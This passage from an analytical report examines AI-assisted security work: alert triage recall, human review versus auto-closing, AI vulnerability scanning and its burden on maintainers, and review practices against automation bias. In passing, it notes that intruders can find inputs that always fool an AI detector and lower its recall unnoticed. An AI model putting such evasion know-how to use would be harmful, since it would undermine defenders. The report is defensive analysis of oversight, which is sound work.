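Full review outperforms unaided work once *r* reaches about 0.83, and auto-closing does so at about 0.93. The first row describes an attack that always fools the AI. It applies if an intruder finds such an attack and keeps using it, even when the AI's average recall is very high.

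These break-even points are rough. Any advantage of full review over unaided work depends on the gap between 88% and 82% on flagged threats, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). If the true difference is zero, full review never beats unaided recall, and at *r* = 0.8 it falls about six points short. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts full review anywhere from 12 points worse to 10 points better than unaided work at *r* = 0.8.

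Bono also reports a control-group recall of 79%, slightly below the 82% and 83% used here. Using 79% lowers the break-even points to about 0.74 and 0.90. If the agent's own mistakes occur on harder emails than the planted mistakes did, unaided analysts would catch fewer of them, and auto-closing would break even somewhat earlier.

A team also has to know its own *r* to use these results. Only a quarter of the practitioners in the SANS survey on AI said they track recall.

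### Is it worth reviewing benign verdicts?

Bono sees little point in reviewing benign verdicts because analysts usually agree with them. But in the trial's figures, at *r* = 0.8, full review catches 81% of threats and auto-closing catches 70%, so review recovers more than a third of the threats that auto-closing would miss. The difference between the two rates is 0.54(1 − *r*), which falls below three percentage points when *r* is 0.95. Bono's conclusion therefore holds for a very accurate agent, but because few threats remain to find rather than because analysts usually agree with the verdicts.

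A better argument for auto-closing is that it saves time. The trial's table labels its times as seconds, but the unit is evidently minutes, since five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, close to the 50.5 it gives for the full queue. The control group's figures, 1.9 minutes for a malicious email and 2.4 for a harmless one, also fit this reading.

The table below applies the trial's rates to the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, 50 of them malicious, with an AI whose recall is 80%. The last row assumes the team acts on every verdict without reading anything.

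| | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41 | 338 | 40 |
| Full review | 41 | 151 | 31 |
| Auto-closing | 35 | 24 | 3 |
| AI's verdicts alone | 40 | 45 | 0 |

Full review catches no more threats than unaided work, but it takes nine fewer hours and wrongly marks 187 fewer emails as malicious. It therefore raises net security at an AI recall where the previous table showed no benefit. Auto-closing misses about six more malicious emails than unaided work but saves about 36 hours, or six hours for each extra miss. This is worthwhile if the team can prevent more harm in six hours of other work than one malicious email causes on average. Auto-closing also avoids 314 needless responses.

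The last row looks surprisingly good because analysts in the trial wrongly cleared 12% of the real threats the agent had flagged. Their review removed about half of the false alarms but also cleared five real threats. However, those analysts worked on another company's mail and lacked the context they would have at their own. The AI in this example also raises more false alarms than the one in the trial, so analysts might trust its warnings less. And if no one reads any of the mail, a drop in the AI's recall will go unnoticed.

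Full review no longer makes sense for a queue of alerts, where real attacks are far rarer. In the earlier example of 100,000 alerts, about 95,000 were labelled benign, and two of those were missed attacks. At the trial's speed and detection rate, analysts would spend about 2,600 hours reading alerts for each missed attack they found.

### When the team can't read everything

Every analyst in the trial finished the queue, but Ndichu and colleagues note that industry reports describe growing backlogs of uninvestigated alerts. A fair comparison between aided and unaided teams has to include the threats an unaided team never gets to.

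Suppose the team without AI has time for only half of the 1,000 emails and picks them at random. Its recall falls from 0.82 to about 0.41. With auto-closing, the team reads only the 85 flagged emails and keeps its recall of 0.70. If it instead used the same 20 hours to read the flagged emails first and then as many of the others as possible, it would read about 60% of the emails labelled benign and reach a recall of about 0.77.

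At *r* = 0.8, auto-closing catches more threats than an unaided team that reads less than about 86% of its queue. Real teams don't pick emails at random, so this threshold is too high. If analysts sorted the emails so that the half they read contained three quarters of the threats, their recall would be about 0.62. That is still below 0.70, but a good existing sorting rule could remove much of the AI's advantage.

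The AI's recall in use may also be lower than its published score. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset tested their systems in production or on live operational data. The rest relied on public benchmarks, simulations or more limited evidence.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked the same question across many kinds of work in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

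People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Microsoft's trial fits this pattern. Across the 25 emails, unaided analysts were right about 68% of the time, analysts who saw the verdicts were right about 83% of the time, and the verdicts were 92% correct. Bono set the 92% figure by planting the errors, so this comparison is only an illustration. The ranking also depends on how success is measured, because unaided analysts, aided analysts and the verdicts alone caught almost equal shares of the threats (82%, 81% and 80%).

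The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
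| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. If so, a specialist who reviews an AI's findings about a familiar program should improve the results a good deal, while an analyst who rechecks an AI's phishing decisions may add mistakes if the AI sorts phishing much better than people do.

The disadvantage of combining people and AI was clearest in tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as analysts do in triage. In tasks where people created something, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. This result doesn't show that AI-written scripts are secure, because a quality score may not measure security.

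The comparison is also somewhat biased against the combinations. A team has to choose between human and AI in advance, but the researchers used whichever scored higher, and the higher of two measured scores tends to be partly due to luck.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in a reply, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same results and found an average of 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

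The evidence for this is tentative, because none of the experiments varied only the feedback, and just 24 results combined feedback with explanations. Still, the claim fits the life-support experiment, in which seeing the aid fail made students more careful. Security analysts rarely get such feedback on the alerts they close.

The original studies mostly predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

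Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Auto-closing divides the work this way, since the AI handles apparently harmless emails and people handle the flagged ones. But the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

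### Flaws that escape review

When the AI writes code, the team also has to count the flaws it puts into use:

escaped flaws = volume × flaw rate × share missed in review.

In a hypothetical example, a team without AI makes 100 changes a year, 40% of them contain a flaw, and reviewers miss 30% of the flaws, so 100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 flaws escape review. With AI, the team makes 200 changes with the same 40% flaw rate, but reviewers miss half the flaws because they are busier. Now 200 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40 flaws escape, more than three times as many.

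To get back to 12 escaped flaws, the reviewers would have to miss only 15% of the flaws, or the flaw rate would have to fall to 12%. The team could also keep making 100 changes and use the time it saves to review them better. If reviewers then missed 20% of the flaws, eight would escape, compared with 12 without the AI.

The evidence for the three factors is uneven. The Meta figures given earlier imply that volume rises to about three times as many lines per developer after a year. The few comparisons of AI-written and human-written code found similar or slightly higher flaw rates for AI. The share of flaws that reviewers miss is the least certain factor, because the studies described earlier did not measure how it changes as volume grows.

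A count of escaped flaws leaves out the benefit of the extra changes. If the 100 extra changes are detection rules that catch intruders, they may prevent more harm than the 28 extra flaws cause. The formula also fits patches poorly. A patch that fails to close a hole leaves the program no more exposed than before, unless it breaks something else or the team drops another safeguard because it believes the hole is closed.

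### Flaws that AI finds

AI can also find flaws in code that people wrote years ago, and in 2026 this became its most impressive contribution to defence. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken two weeks to find the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

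A month later, Mozilla wrote that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had helped it identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). Mozilla fixed them, which improved security for anyone who installed the update.

Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing in early April, before Mozilla's announcement, to give about 50 organisations access to the model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these scans had produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those and judged 90.6% to be real, though they agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%.

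Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic's public count for 22 May, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (2026), was 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to maintainers and 97 known to be patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The share known to be patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number with no known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these may have been patched without Anthropic knowing, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

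Critics have questioned the findings as well as the pace. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's site, complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its claims. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger that Anthropic later published. It listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, so Garrity doubted that over 90% were real.

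That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 245 withdrawals are 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, about what one would expect if 91% were real. Withdrawing a mistaken report is also quicker than fixing a real flaw, so withdrawals should be common among the first cases to close. Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Among the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. A team that ordered its repairs by Claude's ratings would give almost all of them high priority.

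### What the reports cost maintainers

Many of these reports reach small teams such as the one behind curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. During 2025 and early 2026, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws became so frequent that on 1 February 2026 the team stopped paying for vulnerability reports. The quality of the reports then improved sharply, and the team's workload grew.

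Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that vulnerability reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and that handling them took up almost all of his working time. About 15–16% of reports prove to be vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of his posts, so the team assesses six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirms. Each assessment takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports, to give its maintainers a rest.

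Curl's results also show why the share of "real" findings varies so much. A scan with Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a later AI scan with 45 findings. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs.

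Most of these findings were correct observations about the code. The AI was poor at judging whether an attacker could exploit them, which requires knowing how people use the program. Curl is also an unusually hard test, because decades of checking had already removed the flaws that were easier to find.

One of the 45 findings was exactly backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. A maintainer who trusted the scanner and was trying to clear a backlog could have accepted that fix, a commission error with lasting consequences.

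Even so, curl has gained from AI. Other AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year, perhaps a dozen of them for published vulnerabilities. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team rated the flaw high-severity and brought its next release forward.

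Whoever runs the scanner can take over much of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This helps the maintainers, but someone still has to do the checking. Low-quality reports also remain a problem elsewhere. In a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

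### Attackers have AI too

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but neither disclosed nor patched if they discover it independently, and they can run similar models on the same public code to look for it. Livshits argues that attackers have the advantage over defenders here. A defender's automated tests must cover the whole program on a limited budget without damaging working systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. Later models may also find flaws in code that current models failed to break.

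Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can read the patch, work out what it repairs and target users who haven't installed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits, which leaves less time to release and install a fix.

Attackers will have AI whether or not a security team uses its own, and a team that gives up scanning doesn't stop others from scanning its code. The benefits of defensive AI should therefore be weighed only against the extra risk it creates, which comes from attacks that the defender's own disclosures and patches make possible before users update.

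The size of that risk depends on how quickly flaws are patched. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked for slower disclosure because they couldn't keep up. Companies that fix their own code can move faster, and used one of Anthropic's tools to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Security teams that only install other people's patches also have more to do. For example, one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

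### When the balance is positive

In triage, AI most clearly helps teams that would otherwise leave much of their queue unread. A company with no night staff benefits from almost any competent AI that picks out which alerts to read first in the morning. A well-staffed team that already reads every alert has much less to gain. Based on the trial's figures, letting the AI close alerts automatically would lower that team's recall unless the AI caught more than about 93% of the attacks the team actually faces. If analysts still reviewed every alert, the AI would mainly save time and prevent needless responses. Both kinds of team need to check a sample of the alerts the AI has cleared, because an intruder who learns what it lets through can lower its recall without raising any alarm.

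AI-written code raises net security if the team adds it no faster than its reviewers can check it. Similarly, an AI scanner is worth running when the team has enough people to confirm its findings, fix the real flaws and get the fixes installed. For a team with a year's backlog of known flaws, another thousand findings will probably do less for security than a developer who fixes the old ones.

For net security to rise, the hours saved also have to go into other defensive work. In the example of 1,000 emails, auto-closing frees about 36 hours a week, nearly a full-time post. If the organisation cuts that post, it spends less on triage but misses about six more malicious emails a week.

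## Which review practices reduce overreliance?

A team can spend some of the time an AI saves on checking its output. Researchers have tested several ways of organising these checks, mostly outside security, and some of the most popular made no measurable difference.

### A second person, a reminder or a warning

Many security teams already use the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to approve a change. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that their team releases a response playbook only after at least two people agree to it. Reminders to verify AI output take even less effort. Skitka tested both practices, along with training, in a second experiment with the flight task described earlier.

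Of the 144 students, 48 flew four simulated flights alone and 96 flew them in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the automated aid. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives, and the students knew their instruments were always right.

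The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

| What the students learned | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, and people tend to rely too much on such aids, which leads to omission and commission errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the training about automation bias significantly reduced commission errors. It had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the crews. Abstracts of this research differ on which kind of error the training reduced, but it is commission errors in both Skitka's full report and the published abstract by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. A wrong directive may remind trained people of the warning about automation bias, but when the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to recall it.

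The "Verify" prompt and the second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. If both members of a pair had judged the directives independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, pairs would have followed about 1.4 fewer wrong directives than students working alone. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large. The two students evidently did not judge the directives independently, perhaps because both saw the aid's directive before deciding and the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic. A second analyst who approves a closed alert between other tasks, with the AI's verdict on the screen, works under similar conditions.

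The training takes only minutes, so it is worth giving even if its effect is modest. It might also help against false assurances, because a "benign" label is an explicit statement that an analyst can question. But the students flew right after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last for months. Several of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees recommended regular awareness training for security teams, but the interviews did not test whether it works.

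### Assigned and felt accountability

A security chief in the same interviews asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" Naming a responsible person takes little effort and might encourage that person to check more carefully.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested whether accountability reduces overreliance among professional pilots, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

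The researchers made that second comparison after seeing the results, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a later experiment by members of the same group, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students did make fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may already have considered themselves responsible for the flight, so the instruction added little. Security analysts probably resemble the pilots more than the students in this respect.

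Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to remember expected signals that had not been there. A team that asks an analyst to justify a closed alert weeks later may therefore get a sincere but inaccurate account of the evidence. A log of the records the analyst opened would help, although the life-support experiment showed that people can open a record without taking it in.

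### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient they would replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 75% of the time.

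In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. In the first of three forcing designs, they made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The final analysis covered 199 people.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
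|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

In one experiment, cognitive forcing, which pushes people to think before accepting an AI's answer, more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. People without AI still did much better on those questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that having people decide before they see the AI's answer works better than delaying that answer.

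Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the questions, which implies that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, accuracy on those questions was roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without it. At these rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. In the earlier email example, where one benign label in 90 was wrong, forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label did more than about 23 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Analysts won't behave exactly like people judging meals, but these estimates are a reason a team might reserve forcing for decisions where missing a threat would be very harmful.

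In Microsoft's phishing trial, security analysts who never saw the AI's verdicts caught far more of the threats it had wrongly cleared than those who did, though the order of the emails may explain part of the gap. This is indirect evidence that analysts rely less on the AI when they decide before seeing its verdict. The main drawback is that investigating without the AI's help takes longer. In the email example, it added about nine hours to the work.

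More recent tests of cognitive forcing are less encouraging. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking. If those people are also the most likely to accept AI output without reading it, forcing may not help the analysts who need it most.

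In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. The 214 participants were split into four groups: one had to identify the assumptions behind each step, one had to consider what would happen if a step changed, one answered both sets of questions, and one answered neither. The drafts in three of the five tasks contained planted errors.

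Ghosh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants who answered them accepted faulty drafts least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that answered the "what if" questions, not with the group that answered no questions.

In the more detailed analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions questions seem to make people less accurate. However, this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the simple percentages. It also shows people being more accurate on the faulty drafts, where the simple percentages show them being less accurate. The analysis may therefore have predicted mistakes rather than correct answers. If so, the assumptions questions more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with no questions.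 Until someone confirms this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but these produced the worst results. A team that chooses a review practice by asking analysts which they find useful could therefore choose badly.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People often accept an AI's answer because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it lowers that effort. They tested this with mazes because they could vary the difficulty without requiring specialist knowledge.

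In the first study, 340 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the screen. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong answers in small mazes, which were easy to solve. It did reduce how often they accepted them in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. Vasconcelos et al. also expected an effect in the medium mazes but did not find one. *AI Watchdog* reports that across all five studies, with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone.

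In the example of sign-ins from Lisbon and Singapore, an analyst who reads "benign, employee on VPN" knows what to check but still has to find the VPN record. A button that opens the employee's VPN sessions for those forty minutes makes the check much easier. If the session is missing, the analyst has a good chance of noticing, as with the path through the wall.

Every wrong answer in the maze explanations came with a visibly wrong path, but LLM explanations do not reliably expose errors in this way. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees warned that the sources LLMs cite are not always reliable, and another warned that their reasoning can look sound when the answer is wrong. Having ordinary software fetch the record from the log is therefore safer than having the model quote it. Building these links to the log takes engineering work for each type of alert, so it is worthwhile mainly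 for common ones.

### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

The most useful experiment on code review did not involve AI. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change that contained a vulnerability. Some received ordinary instructions, while others were also told to focus on security. The added instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. A security checklist added no significant benefit, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the change.

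This seems to conflict with the flight experiment, where telling students that they must verify the aid had little effect. But an instruction can give people a missing goal more easily than it can correct a lapse of attention. The students already knew what a correct reading looked like and failed to look. Code reviewers usually have several goals, such as making sure a change works and is easy to maintain, and may not be looking for security flaws at all.

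The instruction requires one extra sentence in a review template and more time for closer reading. Braz and colleagues tested it on developers, who are similar to the people who review code in a security team, but only in a single review session. Reviewers who see the instruction on every change for a year could come to ignore it as easily as the word "Verify".

### Planting known threats in the queue

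Airport security uses threat image projection to address the problem of rare threats. An X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the machine shows that the threat was fictional. Screeners therefore see threats regularly and learn immediately when they have missed one.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory search task modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In a 2013 study led by Wolfe, newly trained airport screeners were also more likely to miss targets when targets were rare.

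Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the rarity of targets changes how much evidence people want before reporting one, rather than how well they can recognise one. The AI's "benign" verdicts seem to have had the same effect in Microsoft's trial. In the search experiments, several attempts to correct this change failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare and nobody gave feedback.

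A security team can measure the AI's recall by mixing recorded attacks into the ordinary alerts the AI reviews. It can also measure how often analysts catch the AI's mistakes by giving them known attacks with a false "benign" verdict. Bono did this in Microsoft's trial, so the method is technically feasible with security analysts. But Bono used it to measure their behaviour, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether planting threats regularly makes a security team miss fewer real attacks.

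A team needs to plant a fair number of test threats before the results mean much. If analysts catch 48 of 60, their true detection rate could be from about 68% to 88%. Someone also has to prepare realistic cases and make sure that no one shuts down a real server in response to a test. If all the planted cases come from last year's incidents, analysts may learn to recognise the tests, and the team will learn little about how well they detect new attacks.

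### Checking a sample of closed alerts

When an AI closes alerts automatically, a security team can estimate how many threats the AI misses by having people review a random sample of the closed alerts. Auditors and factory inspectors have long used this kind of check, and the same statistics apply to security alerts. Even if the sample contains no threats, there may still be some among the alerts nobody reviewed.

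Suppose an AI closes 10,000 alerts in a week. An analyst examines 300 at random and finds no threats. If a share *p* of the closed alerts were real threats, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the closed alerts were threats, but 1% of 10,000 closed alerts is still 100 threats. If the AI flagged 40 real threats that week, its recall could be as low as 40 out of 140, or 29%.

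The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises every threat in the sample. The table below instead uses the detection rates from Microsoft's trial for analysts who did and did not see the AI's verdict. The hours are calculated at 2.4 minutes for each closed alert, the time the trial's unaided analysts spent on a harmless email.

| Closed alerts examined, no threats found | Most threats possible, perfect analyst | Verdict hidden (83% caught) | Verdict shown (54% caught) | Hours |
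|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 | 350 | 540 | 4 |
| 300 | 100 | 120 | 180 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 34 | 54 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 120 |

Hiding the AI's verdicts from the analysts who check the sample takes little extra work and makes a finding of no threats considerably more informative. However, threats will be very rare in such a sample, so analysts may catch a smaller share of them than they did in the trial. Planting a few known threats in the sample would show how often analysts miss them and help analysts miss fewer.

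A team can combine samples from several weeks. Ten clean weekly samples of 300 lower the limit to about 0.1%, provided that neither the AI nor the attacks changed during that time. That condition no longer holds if an intruder learns what the AI lets through.

Sampling works best when the AI misses threats fairly often. In the earlier email example, ten of the 915 emails labelled benign were malicious, so a sample of 300 would probably contain about three. But the queue of 100,000 alerts had only two missed attacks among about 95,000 benign labels, so a sample of 300 would have a 0.6% chance of including either one. When misses are that rare, feeding recorded attacks to the AI gives far more information about its recall.

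Analysts can also review the closed alerts that look riskiest, such as those involving administrators' accounts. They will probably find more threats that way, but the calculation above holds only for a random sample. A team with 12 hours could split them between the two kinds of review.

### Tests that don't depend on a reviewer's judgement

For a patch or detection rule, a team can replace part of the human review with a test. It can require that every new rule detect a recorded attack before the rule goes live, and that the original exploit fail against every patch before the ticket closes. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees proposed this kind of automatic validation to guard against overreliance. People's trust in the AI matters less if a faulty rule can't pass the test, although testing doesn't reduce that trust.

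Software developers have long worked this way. However, the patch benchmarks showed that rerunning the known exploit can miss most of the bad patches. Requiring only that test could even increase overreliance, because a passing result would give the engineer another reason to accept a bad patch. The requirement also has to include variants of the exploit and tests of normal behaviour.

The test must also come from a source other than the AI that wrote the rule. In the earlier PowerShell example, the AI used the wrong name for a field in the team's logs. If the same AI also invented a log entry to test the rule, it could repeat the mistake, and the rule would pass. Testing the rule against a log recorded in the team's own SIEM would expose the error. The main burden is collecting such logs and keeping them up to date. No published study appears to have measured how much these requirements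 reduce missed attacks in a working security team.

### What the rules and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. *Article 14* requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

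Making people aware of automation bias does not eliminate it. In Skitka's experiment, students who had just learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that its awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

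Article 14 requires a second person only when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation is important because the pairs in the flight experiment, who worked together, did no better than individuals.

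These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guideline on human oversight under Article 14.

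Even then, most AI tools in a security operations centre will remain outside Article 14. Recital 55, as published by ai-act-law.eu, excludes components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI that watches an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff, which is not high-risk because it operates independently of the systems that control the grid. An AI that detects anomalies in the grid's operating data to support shutdown decisions is high-risk. A product that did both would not be used solely for cybersecurity, so its provider could not rely on the exclusion.

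The Act's rule on AI literacy applies more widely, to every organisation that uses AI professionally. It originally required these organisations to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy, but since the Digital Omnibus they only have to take measures to support its development. A European security team could meet this duty with a lesson on automation bias, but the rule doesn't require one.

Outside the EU, official guidance is mostly voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists automation bias and overreliance among the risks of generative AI in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024). In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the systems that run power stations, factories and other physical processes. The agencies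 recommend keeping people involved in important decisions and warn that dependence on AI can erode operators' skills. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees feared the same for security analysts and compared it to people losing the ability to read a map.

### When required review becomes a formality

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Requiring human review can then do harm, because it makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use and leaves the reviewer to take the blame. Green proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, institutions should have to justify using it and show that the planned oversight works.

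This objection is serious in security because of the number of alerts. If a policy requires people to review all 10,000 closed alerts each week, and each review takes 2.4 minutes, the work needs 400 hours, or about ten full-time analysts. Two analysts would have about 29 seconds for each alert, which is barely enough time to read the AI's explanation, let alone open the logs. The records would still show that a person had approved every closure.

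Human review can catch some of the AI's mistakes. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught about half of the threats the AI had wrongly cleared, but they had only 25 emails to judge. Nobody has published comparable figures for analysts with half a minute per alert. The monitoring experiments, in which people missed far more failures when they had other tasks, suggest those analysts would catch a much smaller share.

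The same two analysts could instead spend 12 hours examining 300 random closures, with the verdicts hidden, and the other 68 hours investigating the alerts most likely to matter. Where a policy still requires a person to approve every item, a manager can plant threats to test whether that approval catches attacks. If reviewers with 29 seconds per alert miss nearly all the planted attacks, the manager has evidence for hiring more reviewers or changing the policy.
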